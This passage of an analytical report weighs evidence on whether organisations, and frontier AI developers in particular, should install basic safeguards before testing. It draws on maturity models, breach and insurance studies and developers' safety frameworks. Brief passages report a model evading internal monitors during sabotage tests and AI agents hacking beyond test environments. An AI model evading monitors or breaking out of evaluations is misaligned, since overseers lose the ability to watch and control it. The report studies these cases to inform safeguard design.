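| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On average, the level 2 practices came at step 2.0, the level 3 practices at step 2.3 and the level 4 practices at step 3.6. Levels 2 and 3 were therefore barely in sequence, while level 4 tended to come later. "Unsupported" seems slightly too harsh for the order as a whole, but it is fair for the boundary between levels 2 and 3, which Paulk and colleagues defended most firmly when they argued for fixing management before engineering.

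The result only partly supports the idea of putting basics first. Change control, a basic practice, came at the first step, but so did reviews, which are a way of checking the work. Organisations in this study seem to have adopted control and checking together, many of them before they could plan a project properly.

El Emam and Goldenson object to using this order as a guide because the data did not come only from successful organisations, so following it could lead to failure as easily as to success. Most organisations may just start with whatever is cheapest or most familiar.

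Looking only at successful organisations would not fully solve the problem. In an invented example, 100 companies start with reviews and 30 succeed, while 20 start with planning and 15 succeed. Two-thirds of the successful companies started with reviews, so a researcher who studied only the successes would recommend starting with reviews. But 75% of the companies that started with planning succeeded, compared with 30% of those that started with reviews. Researchers need to study the failures as well. Even then, planning first may not explain the difference, because the companies that chose it may have been better run to begin with.

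A popular model is also hard to test because it influences the organisations that researchers study. El Emam and Goldenson mention an unpublished study of a rival standard, ISO/IEC 15504, which strongly indicated that organisations reached its capability levels in the prescribed order. But the organisations had joined a trial of the standard, so they were already inclined to follow it. The assessors may also have been inclined to see the expected order.

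The same problem affects a much larger study, *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002), which analysed 676 CMM assessments from January 2000 to April 2002. The CMM's key process areas fell into three groups, one for level 2, one for level 3, and one for levels 4 and 5 combined. Within each group, the ratings rose and fell together closely enough to meet the usual standard for making important decisions. This supports the way the CMM groups its practices, except for the boundary between levels 4 and 5.

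But by 2000, organisations had spent years and a lot of money working towards CMM levels, and the US Air Force had encouraged potential contractors to reach level 3. A company that wants a level 3 rating will adopt all the level 3 areas, whether or not they are naturally connected. The ratings for those areas would then correlate because companies were working towards the same target. Jung and Goldenson set out to study the consistency of the ratings, not to test the order of adoption.

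Users liked having an order even though the evidence for it was weak. In one survey that El Emam and Goldenson describe, over 80% of respondents said the CMM gave valuable direction about the order of improvements. Yet 70% said their organisation had achieved only moderate, limited or little success in acting on the recommendations from its assessment, and 49% reported a lot of disillusionment over the lack of improvement. Most organisations can work on only a few improvements at a time, so a list that ends arguments about what to do next could be useful even if another list would work equally well.

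El Emam and Goldenson conclude that organisations should treat the prescribed path as a suggestion and depart from it when they have a good business reason. They cite an aerospace company's report that business demands often called for improvements in an order contrary to the CMM's. Their review found that organisations with better processes tended to perform better, which supports having the practices but does not show whether the order matters.

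### One level for the whole organisation, or one for each practice

The CMM gave a whole organisation a single level and each practice area a fixed place in the sequence. El Emam and Goldenson call this a staged design. ISO/IEC 15504 used a continuous design, in which assessors rated each process separately on a scale from 0 to 5. A company could be at level 4 for testing and level 1 for training, and the standard didn't require it to improve one process before another.

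A continuous design still sets an order, but within each process. At level 1, people get the work done. At level 2 they plan and track it, at level 3 they follow a standard method, at level 4 they measure that method, and at level 5 they keep improving it. Under this design, a company could start red teaming informally at once, but it would have to plan and document the exercises before it could claim to do them well. This is easier to defend than a rule that delays red teaming until other practices, such as staff training, are in place, because poor documentation clearly weakens a red-team exercise, while staff training is much less closely connected to it.

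When industry, government and the Software Engineering Institute combined several older models into CMMI, they kept both designs. CrossTalk (2000), a journal of defence software engineering, published an article on how to choose between them. The choice made CMMI more flexible, but it also suggests its developers no longer saw the staged order as the only sensible path.

The contents of the levels have changed too. The Process Group, a consultancy, compared CMMI version 2.0 with the previous version and found that some practices had moved from level 3 to level 2. One reasonable addition to level 2 was finding out what the people affected by a product need from it. If a practice is advanced in one edition and basic in the next, its level probably reflects a committee's judgement more than a fixed law of how organisations develop.

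Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim went further in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book about what makes software teams perform well. They argued that organisations should improve particular capabilities instead of trying to reach maturity levels. In their view, maturity models treat improvement as something an organisation can finish, and prescribe the same path to teams with different problems. They also objected that such models tend to measure which tools and practices a team has rather than whether its results have improved, and that a fixed definition of the top level goes out of date as technology and competitors change.

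This criticism applies especially to AI, where isolation that was adequate for one model may fail with the next. A company with a certificate for "level 3 isolation" could easily keep trusting it too long. But under the capability approach, a team that picks whichever capability it expects to bring the biggest improvement may overlook a dull prerequisite, such as a record of which version it tested, because that record improves nothing until somebody needs it. A short list of real prerequisites would solve this problem without bringing back the levels.

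Australia's Essential Eight uses levels differently. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, selected eight protections: updating applications, updating operating systems, multi-factor authentication, limiting administrator privileges, controlling which programs can run, restricting macros in Microsoft Office, hardening other user applications, and making regular backups. Each has requirements at three levels, which correspond to increasingly capable attackers. The agency advises organisations to reach the same level on all eight before moving to a higher level on any of them.

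Under the Essential Eight, an organisation builds a modest version of all eight practices and then strengthens them all, whereas under the CMM it completes one set of practices and then adds another. The Essential Eight's approach makes sense when an attacker can choose where to strike, because excellent control over which programs can run won't stop someone who logs in with a stolen administrator password.

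An AI developer could apply the same idea to its first evaluation of an agent. It could block the agent's internet access, save the transcripts, record the model version, run a few dozen tasks and have someone ready to stop the test. As its models became more capable, it would improve all of these at about the same rate. This avoids both an elaborate evaluation with no records and a year of security work before any testing. It is only an analogy, because the Essential Eight are all protections and the agency's advice did not cover when to test. Equal effort can also be wasteful. A developer whose agent can only produce text gains little from a second layer of isolation.

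### Maturity models for AI

*Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023), by Microsoft researchers, presents one of the more careful maturity models for AI. It describes 24 dimensions, each with five levels, arranged in a pyramid of three layers. The bottom layer covers organisational foundations, including leadership, policy, compliance processes and tooling. The middle layer covers how teams approach the work, including how well different disciplines collaborate. The top layer covers the practical work of identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring risks.

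Vorvoreanu and colleagues imply an order when they write that the foundations often have to be in place before an organisation can make progress on the other two layers. They also tell users to satisfy all the criteria of one level before moving to the next. But they advise against calculating an overall score, because some dimensions matter more than others and some depend on others. A top rating for tooling, for example, doesn't have the same effect as a top rating for leadership and culture.

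This pyramid doesn't support putting logging and access control before evaluation, though it could easily be cited as if it did. Its foundations are leadership and teamwork, and AI security is in the top layer, along with measuring and monitoring risks and transparency within the organisation. Two models can therefore both recommend "foundations first" and disagree completely about what the foundations are. Getting leadership and teamwork right before either security or evaluation, as the pyramid recommends, may be good advice, as OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June 2026 suggests.

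The Microsoft model is based on the opinions of specialists and practitioners. The researchers interviewed 47 of them about which practices they considered more or less mature, then worked with 56 experts inside the company to refine the dimensions and write the levels, consulting 90 people in total. This is a good way to learn what practitioners regard as maturity, but it can't show that teams that followed the order caused less harm, and Vorvoreanu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe the top level as highly aspirational, and they had yet to try the model with Microsoft's own teams when they published. They recommend using it as a map for discussion, and Microsoft now presents it as a tool for strategic planning workshops.

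A 2024 model by Ravit Dotan and colleagues is based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, which usually has to happen before anyone can decide what to measure. But the functions are not levels, and NIST expects organisations to go back and forth between them. Dotan and colleagues score how thoroughly a company carries out the recommended activities, so the scores could show that it measures risks well but manages them badly, for example by running many evaluations and rarely acting on them. The scores aren't evidence that the company should have started with something else, because Dotan and colleagues did not test how different orders affect outcomes.

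A third scheme, on a consultancy's page headed *There are four distinct stages of RAI maturity* (RAI means responsible AI), has organisations start with data and privacy and then expand to other areas. Those at the third stage are still behind on the human side, and only those at the fourth perform well on everything. Privacy may come first because it supports the other practices, or because privacy laws were already in force when these companies began using AI. If the laws are the reason, the order would mainly reflect the history of legislation, and a company in a country with different laws would have no reason to copy it.

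Maturity models usually go untested. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* (Alshareef et al., 2025) cites a review of 409 articles on maturity models published between 1973 and 2017, of which only 12, or 3%, dealt with validation. To help organisations choose a model, Alshareef et al. developed a way to score the quality of maturity models. The models they scored received between 83.3% and 93.2%. The scores cover qualities such as a clear structure, an assessment method and support for users. A model could score well on all of these and still put its practices in the wrong order.

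Researchers have started to collect data that could support a better test. One recent survey measured the responsible AI maturity of 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and asked about their technical safeguards. If researchers surveyed the same organisations every year and recorded their incidents and when they adopted each safeguard, they would learn whether those that began with the basics did better than those that began with testing.

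## What data on breaches and performance say about basics first

Most security studies record only which practices an organisation has when it responds. To test whether order matters, a survey would need to track adoption dates and incidents at comparable organisations that adopted the same practices in different orders.

Adoption dates are not enough either, unless some organisations have only one of the practices. As an invented example, suppose 100 companies have the following incidents in a year.

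| Practices in place | Incidents if each practice works alone | Incidents if red teaming needs access control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Access control only | 5 | 5 |
| Red teaming only | 8 | 10 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

Companies that use access control alone for a year and add red teaming in the second have 9 incidents over the two years in either case. Companies that start with red teaming have 12 in the first case and 14 in the second. Starting with access control is better in both cases, but in the first case only because the more effective practice started earlier, which is the economic claim. The logical claim holds only in the second case. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart without looking at companies that have red teaming but no access control.

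### Cyber Essentials

The best-studied set of basic controls is probably Cyber Essentials, a British certificate launched in 2014. It covers five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection, and prompt security updates. Logging is not included, so the scheme tests only part of what AI developers would count as basic. Anne W explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that government specialists had investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

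Two technical studies tested the controls more systematically. The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) summarises both. In 2015, Such and colleagues analysed 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, and found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019, they examined 137 vulnerabilities that applied to 20 small and medium-sized firms, and found that the controls dealt fully with 69% and partly with another 29%. This is good evidence that the controls block common attacks when they are in place and working. It doesn't show how often certified firms keep them working, or how many attackers would find another way in.

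Pye Tait Consulting compared 606 current or former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never held one. It asked about confidence rather than measuring breaches, because attacks are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. Of the holders, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected against a common attack. But the organisations without certificates were similarly confident, and Pye Tait Consulting thinks they were probably overconfident. If so, confidence is a poor measure of protection in both groups.

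The certificate holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. They may be overestimating this, but if they are right, the certificate mostly identifies organisations that were already careful, and comparing them with uncertified organisations will overstate the scheme's effect.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims are a better measure than confidence because a claim usually means that something went wrong. British organisations with a turnover below £20 million get free cyber insurance with certification, and officials have used claims data to promote the scheme. The reported advantage of certified organisations has grown quickly.

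| Source | Reported difference for certified organisations |
|---|---|
| NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) | 60% less likely to need to claim (small and medium-sized firms) |
| NCSC's 2023 review, using 2022 claims | 80% fewer claims than holders of the same policy without certification |
| Anne W, November 2024 | 92% less likely to claim |

The controls may have become more effective, but they didn't change enough to obviously explain a rise from 60% to 92%. The three figures may also be based on different groups or definitions. Anne W attributes the last figure to the provider of the free insurance and doesn't give the number of claims or the method.

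Selection alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 policies and careless firms make 20, with or without a certificate. If all the certified firms are careful and only half of the uncertified ones are, the certified firms make 1 claim per 1,000 policies and the others make 10.5, which is a difference of about 90%. Real firms don't divide this neatly, and the technical studies give good reason to expect some real benefit from the controls. But nobody can tell from the 92% figure how large that benefit is.

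Another difference comes from the free policy, which pays up to £25,000. Some certified firms told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had larger policies elsewhere. Such a firm might claim on its larger policy after a serious attack, and the free insurer would never hear about it.

Certificates are also so rare that the certified group could easily be unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had one in early 2024. Some government contracts require certification, and 35% of certificate holders said this was their main reason for first getting one. Researchers might reduce the selection problem by comparing similar contractors just inside and just outside the requirement, since the rule, rather than the firm's own caution, would then explain most of the difference in certification.

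Insurers have a strong interest in learning which controls work because they may have to pay for a whole incident. A security vendor's warranty covers only the vendor's own product, as the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, points out. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Clients that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded services, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Even clients that used multi-factor authentication everywhere it mattered were only 1.4 times less likely to have one.

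That ranking is a sensible guide to where a company might spend first, and hardening is certainly a basic measure, but the ranking is based on association and does not test the order of adoption. Firms that harden every machine probably do many other things well, and applicants who want cheap insurance have a reason to overstate their security. Comparisons from vendors need even more caution. Adam, in *ROI の定量化* (“Quantifying ROI”), reports for the security company Sophos that customers of managed detection services, in which outside specialists watch a firm's systems, made claims 97.5% smaller on average than firms with only protection software on their computers. This would favour an advanced service over a basic one, but Sophos sells the service, and firms that can pay for outside specialists may differ from the others in many ways.

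### When incidents cause the controls

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) comes closer to the right design because it follows the same medium and large businesses and richer charities over several years. Its fifth round covered 794 organisations. Those that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to have improved their adherence to the five Cyber Essentials controls by their next interview, while those with minor incidents showed no clear change.

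Problems may therefore lead organizations to adopt good controls, as may have happened in the cities that King and Kraemer studied. A survey taken soon after a breach would then record a breached firm with good access control, which could make useful controls look useless or even harmful.

The survey also found that organisations often abandon good practices. Between interviews, it recorded a 31% gain and a 20% loss in adherence to at least one of the main security standards. A single adoption date would therefore be misleading for many organisations, and researchers would need to know when each practice was working. The latest analysis concentrates on how behaviour changes, so it doesn't yet show whether any order of adoption leads to fewer incidents.

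### Technology that hospitals have but may not use

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) asked in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* whether it matters how an organisation adopts security technology. They distinguished substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds the technology into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it has the technology mainly to look respectable. They compared symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm sticker and no alarm.

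The study covered about 80% of US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and included 938 breaches. It measured a hospital's investment by counting how many of ten technologies the hospital had each year and averaging the counts. The ten technologies, which included antivirus software, a firewall, encryption, intrusion detection and iris scanning, had equal weight.

No database records whether a hospital is sincere about security, so Angst and colleagues inferred it with a growth mixture model. This assumes that the hospitals belong to two hidden classes, each with its own trend in breaches, and finds the trends that best fit the data. Within each class, the model is roughly

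log odds of a breach = (*a* + *bS*) + (*c* + *dS*)*t*

where *S* is the hospital's average number of technologies and *t* is the number of years since 2005. The odds are the chance of a breach divided by the chance of no breach. The model gives each hospital a probability of belonging to each class. Angst and colleagues then checked which kinds of hospital tended to fall into the class with the steeply rising trend. They had predicted that symbolic adopters would be older, smaller, for-profit, religious, less innovative with technology, part of smaller hospital groups, and teaching hospitals. All the predictions held except the last, which came out the other way round.

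By 2013, the model's predicted chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic class than in the substantive one. In the substantive class, it rose in the first year and then stayed fairly flat. Angst and colleagues concluded that security technology needs deep integration to work, and that the benefit takes at least a year to appear.

The argument is partly circular. The model sorted hospitals by their breach records, and the researchers called the class with the worse record symbolic, so the symbolic class was bound to have more breaches. The independent support comes from the hospitals' characteristics, but there are other explanations for their link to breaches. An old, small hospital may have outdated computers and too few staff even if it is sincere about security.

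The symbolic class, which had the worse record, must also be small. Only about 2% of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the gap between the classes was 38 percentage points, at most about one hospital in 18 can have belonged to it. The class may represent a few hospitals with repeated trouble rather than a common style of management.

The technology coefficients are even harder to reconcile with the conclusion. In the model, one more technology changes the log odds of a breach by *b* + *dt*.

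| Class | *b* | *d* | Change in odds per extra technology, 2005 | Change in odds per extra technology, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 0.38 | 0.02 | +46% | +72% |
| Symbolic | −0.12 | 0.06 | −11% | +43% |

Neither the 0.02 nor the −0.12 is statistically distinguishable from zero. Even if both are zero, hospitals with more security technology had higher odds of a breach in both classes by 2013. Angst and colleagues therefore found no direct protective effect of the technology, even among hospitals that supposedly used it properly, and they acknowledge that their two hypotheses about such benefits failed.

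More technology probably doesn't cause breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new systems attracts hackers, or that hospitals with more to protect buy more security technology. To test whether breaches were prompting the purchases, they shifted the years in their analysis, and the results barely changed. Better detection is another possible explanation, because a hospital with an intrusion detection system may discover breaches that a hospital without one would miss.

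How breaches were counted adds to the uncertainty. If a hospital group had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in the group as breached, because most shared a patient index. A single breach at a large group could therefore count as dozens. This rule gave 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson, which didn't use it, found 234.

The study is of limited use on the order of adoption, mainly because it averages each hospital's count of installed products over nine years, which removes the dates, and counts iris scanners alongside firewalls, which removes the distinction between advanced and basic. It does give some support to the suspicion that a list of installed products is a bad measure of security. Kwon and Johnson (2014) come a little closer to addressing timing. They reported that healthcare organisations that invested in security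 before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested after one. This is evidence for acting early, but not for adopting any particular practice first.

### The sand cone

Researchers in operations management have studied order more directly, in factories. In *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance* (1990), Kasra Ferdows and Arnoud De Meyer proposed that a factory's strengths can build on one another if managers develop them in the right sequence: quality, then dependability, then speed, then cost. Many researchers had assumed that a factory must trade one strength for another, such as quality for low cost.

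In a factory, defective parts need rework, which makes deliveries late. Late deliveries force everyone to hold spare stock, which slows production. Once the defects and delays are gone, costs fall without much direct cutting. A manager who cuts costs first may remove the inspectors and bring the defects back.

Ferdows and De Meyer compared this to building a cone of sand, in which the sand stands for managers' effort and money. To make the cone taller, you must keep widening its base. A factory that starts working on speed must therefore keep improving quality and dependability. Under this model, managers can work on other goals before quality is finished. In this respect, it resembles Australia's Essential Eight more than a strict ladder of levels.

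A survey of European manufacturers gave the idea some support, but later results conflict. In 2004, Rosenzweig and Roth found a similar progression among high-technology manufacturers. The same year, Flynn and Flynn studied factories in five countries and found little support for a universal sequence, since the pattern differed between countries. In 2010, Rosenzweig and Easton combined many earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found no general trade-off between the strengths, as factories that did well on one tended to do well on others.

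That result supports the claim that strengths can accumulate, but it is little evidence of which came first. Suppose quality improves dependability, dependability improves speed and speed lowers cost, and each link has a correlation of 0.5. Quality and speed will then have a correlation of 0.25, and quality and low cost will have one of about 0.13. The correlations would be the same if the causes ran the other way, from low cost to speed to dependability to quality, so a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the recommended sequence from its reverse.

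The argument for the sand cone model is therefore good, but the evidence is mixed, even in the field that has tested it most. Applying the model to AI requires a further inference, because its layers are results, such as few defects, while logging and red teaming are activities. A company can start logging quickly and still have unreliable logs a year later.

### Breaches of AI systems

The most quoted statistic in favour of basics first for AI comes from IBM's annual survey of data breaches. IBM (2025) found that 13% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. In the next edition, more than 20% had suffered such a breach (IBM, 2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of those organisations lacked proper access controls.

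The 92% figure means little until we know how many organisations that were not breached also lacked the controls. If 92% of burgled houses and 92% of all houses have no guard dog, the figures don't show that guard dogs prevent burglary.

IBM's 2026 study allows a rough comparison, because only 40% of all the organisations in it said they used access controls on AI models and data. In a sample of 600, close to the actual 602, that means 240 had the controls and 360 lacked them. If 120 organisations had an AI breach, about 110 of those lacked the controls and 10 had them. The chance of an AI breach would then be about 31% (110/360) without the controls and 4% (10/240) with them.

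The difference would be that large only if both questions meant the same thing, but one was about *proper* access controls and the other about any use of them. After a breach, people may well decide that the controls they had weren't proper. If only 60 of the 600 organisations had proper controls, the chance of a breach would be similar without them (20%) and with them (17%).

A deeper problem with the sample is that all 602 organisations had suffered a data breach of some kind. Those without an AI breach were included because they had another kind of breach, so they can't represent organisations that had none. To find out how much AI access controls help, IBM would have to ask companies with no breach the same question.

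The two most common reported causes, at 27% each, were mistakes in cloud settings and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins. Ordinary security measures address both. But the costliest attacks targeted the models themselves. Attacks that reconstructed private training data from a model's answers cost $6.07 million on average, and attacks that hid instructions in a model's input cost $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. A company going by frequency would start with the surrounding systems, but the cost of each incident might be a reason to test the model early too.

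The same survey can also support the opposite order. Companies that used AI and automation in their security work had breach costs almost $2 million lower, so by the reasoning people apply to the 92%, every company should buy those tools first. IBM sells both kinds of product, and richer or better-run companies may be more likely to have either.

Some basics seem to be getting rarer as companies adopt AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations in the latest survey required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier. These figures cover only breached organisations. Without such a rule, it is hard to keep an inventory of the AI in use.

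### The missing data on AI developers

These surveys mostly cover companies that use AI, and there are too few frontier developers to study with the same methods. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, five put the basics first and five put testing first. One of the first five and four of the second five have a serious incident. Even if order made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 10% of the time. The ten would also differ in size, model ability and the number of attackers they attract.

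Ranking developers by published incidents could also make good logging look dangerous, much as security technology did in the hospital data. Anthropic found its runaway hacking tests by searching its old transcripts. A developer that had kept no transcripts would have had nothing to search and might have reported no incidents. Developers also choose what to disclose, and they rarely publish when they adopted each safeguard or how many attacks failed.

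Comparing tests instead of companies would give researchers far more cases. For every batch of tests, a developer could record whether someone had checked the isolation beforehand, the logs were complete and a monitor was running. Reviewers who didn't know which of these were in place could then search each batch's network records for forbidden connections, which are easier to study than serious break-ins because they are more common. To separate the effect of the checks from the effect of the task, the developer could introduce a new check in randomly chosen batches first, as long as every batch already had enough isolation to be safe. So far, developers have published accounts of particular incidents but no comparisons of this kind.

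## Why frontier developers test first and add safeguards afterwards

Without such comparisons, the best guide to why frontier developers test first is the reasoning in their own safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework under which they apply certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous capability. The test comes first because its result determines how much protection the model gets.

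### How the if-then design works

The most explicit version is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each area, it rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if the model creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

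Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, such as red teaming by experts. If the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm in place before release. If it reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

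Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert threshold below each critical capability level, to warn that a model may reach the level before its next full assessment. The framework also recommends a security level for each capability, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2+ for a model that could greatly help cyber attackers, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of Google DeepMind's AI research teams.

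The alert has to come early enough to cover the wait until the next test and the time it takes to install safeguards. Suppose a score of *T* is dangerous, scores rise by *g* points a month, tests happen every *m* months and installation takes *k* months. The alert should be set no higher than *T* − *g*(*m* + *k*). With invented values of *T* = 80, *g* = 5, *m* = 3 and *k* = 2, that is 55. A model that scores just under 55 will score about 70 at its next test and reach 80 two months later, as the safeguards come into use.

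Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still matches thresholds with safeguards. But it separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic also found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid". The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about a model's risk, and leaves open which safeguards would support that argument.

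### The case for testing first

Developers can't easily predict which protections a future model will need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model might be dangerous in any of five ways but is in fact dangerous in only one. Testing for all five dangers costs $5 million, and safeguards cost $20 million per danger. A developer that tests first spends $25 million, while one that protects against all five spends $100 million. With a budget of $40 million and no tests, a developer could protect against only two of the five, and would have a 40% chance of covering the real danger.

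Safeguards can be demanding enough to affect when developers add them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Google DeepMind recommends only security level 2+ for models that help cyber attackers, partly because it thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

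Postponing a test also has a downside, because a model is just as dangerous when nobody has measured its abilities. If a developer postpones a test for six months to tidy up its inventory and permissions but keeps training and using the model, the danger remains and the staff know less about it. The delay makes people safer only if the developer also stops training and using the model. OpenAI limits its tracked areas to harms that are immediate or impossible to undo, so it can't wait for accidents to show which areas need attention.

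Test results can also lead a company to strengthen its basic safeguards. In August 2026, Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, did unexpectedly well in the company's hacking tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. It listed new requirements: isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption and stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI also paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet them.

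Further tests confirmed the rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted.

The tests also exposed a weakness in one safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A developer that installed the monitors without testing them against this model would have trusted them too much.

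### Where the case runs into trouble

Astra is weaker evidence for testing first than it looks, because the July break-in at Hugging Face had already prompted much of the security work. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened isolation, paused some training for two weeks, cut standing privileges and began improving its security logs. The accident had exposed gaps that OpenAI would have needed to close whatever rating Astra received.

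OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* warned that a model with High hacking ability that could also work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring. If so, OpenAI could lose its ability to track every other risk. By July 2026, it had rated the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, as High.

So the condition for requiring safeguards had been met before the break-in, and the problem was which safeguards it required. OpenAI required strong security controls for High models, but it required safeguards against misaligned hacking models only for "large-scale internal deployment", which doesn't obviously include a test. Google DeepMind similarly requires its safeguards against misuse before external release, but not for internal use or further development. These rules make sense if the main danger comes from customers, but they leave a gap when the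 model itself can cause harm during the evaluation.

Protection for the weights can't wait for a test result either, because someone can steal a model as soon as it exists. OpenAI strengthened its protection of Astra's weights after learning that the model might be Critical. Until then, the weights had the protection OpenAI thought suitable for a less dangerous model. There is no sign that anyone stole them. Developers can reduce this risk by basing protection on the abilities they expect a model to have. OpenAI partly does this under its framework, starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

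A threshold also gives false assurance if the score is wrong. In the earlier example, suppose broken tools lower every score by 10 points and nobody checks the transcripts. A model that just misses the alert at 55 has a true ability of about 65. By the next test it has reached 80, and the alert goes off with two months of installation still to do. OpenAI sensibly treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but the developer needs records of the runs to estimate how much more capable the model might be.

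### Deciding and installing

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the order in which a developer makes decisions from the order in which it installs safeguards. The developer needs test results to decide on some safeguards, but others must be working before it can run the test safely or trust the result.

| Safeguard | Is a test result needed to choose it? | When it has to work |
|---|---|---|
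| Isolation of the test environment | No, though expected ability affects how strong it must be | Before the first test |
| Transcripts and a record of the model version | No | Before the first test |
| Protection of the weights | Only to adjust its strength | As soon as the weights exist |
| Monitoring of agents for unauthorised actions | Only to adjust its strength | Before the agent gets tools |
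| Filters for requests about biological weapons | Yes | Before release |
| Restrictions on who can use hacking features | Yes | Before release |

In the example, testing first saves $75 million, all of it on specialised safeguards like those in the last two rows. It saves nothing on isolation or transcripts, because all five tests need them.

Slow installation is another reason to start early. Suppose the developer in the alert example needs six months to collect its logs in one place before its monitoring can work. Installation then takes eight months instead of two, and the alert threshold has to drop from 55 to 25. Nearly every model might set off an alert that low, so the developer would in effect be building the log system in advance. Alternatively, it could pause when the alert goes off and wait for installation to finish.

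In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. But on 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, it was still describing changes to the framework as future work. It had specified new controls quickly, but a significant number of jobs were still paused while staff moved them to more secure environments. Rebuilding systems to meet new requirements may take weeks, even when a company can write the requirements in a day.

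Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything." The plan appears in a table in its policy, beside the threshold for automated AI research, which is one of the most demanding. Anthropic already keeps transcripts of its tests and may finish the rest of the work long before a model crosses that threshold. But anyone who read the table as a schedule would delay a practice that also helps with every lower threshold.

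### What laws and official guidance ask for

Governments mostly require basic practices and testing side by side.

| Rule or guidance | Basic practices | Testing | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation | Evaluations, if the model poses systemic risk | None set |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logging and documentation | Testing before sale | Everything before sale |
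| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Inventory, under "govern" | Under "measure" | Suggests govern, then map, then measure or manage |
| Australia's foundations guidance | A responsible leader and a list of AI systems | A simple test before use; stress tests later | Two steps |
| California's SB 53 | Those in the developer's own framework | Those in the developer's own framework | None set |

The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains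 that providers of systemic-risk models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU a safety framework.

Another exception, in Article 2, matters more for the order of safeguards because it exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A hacking test of an unreleased model may therefore fall outside the Act, even though isolation matters most during such a test.

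The logging duty in Article 12 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not general-purpose models as such. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the duty's starting date. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

NIST's suggested sequence gives some support to basics first, since an inventory of AI systems belongs to the governing function, where organisations usually start.

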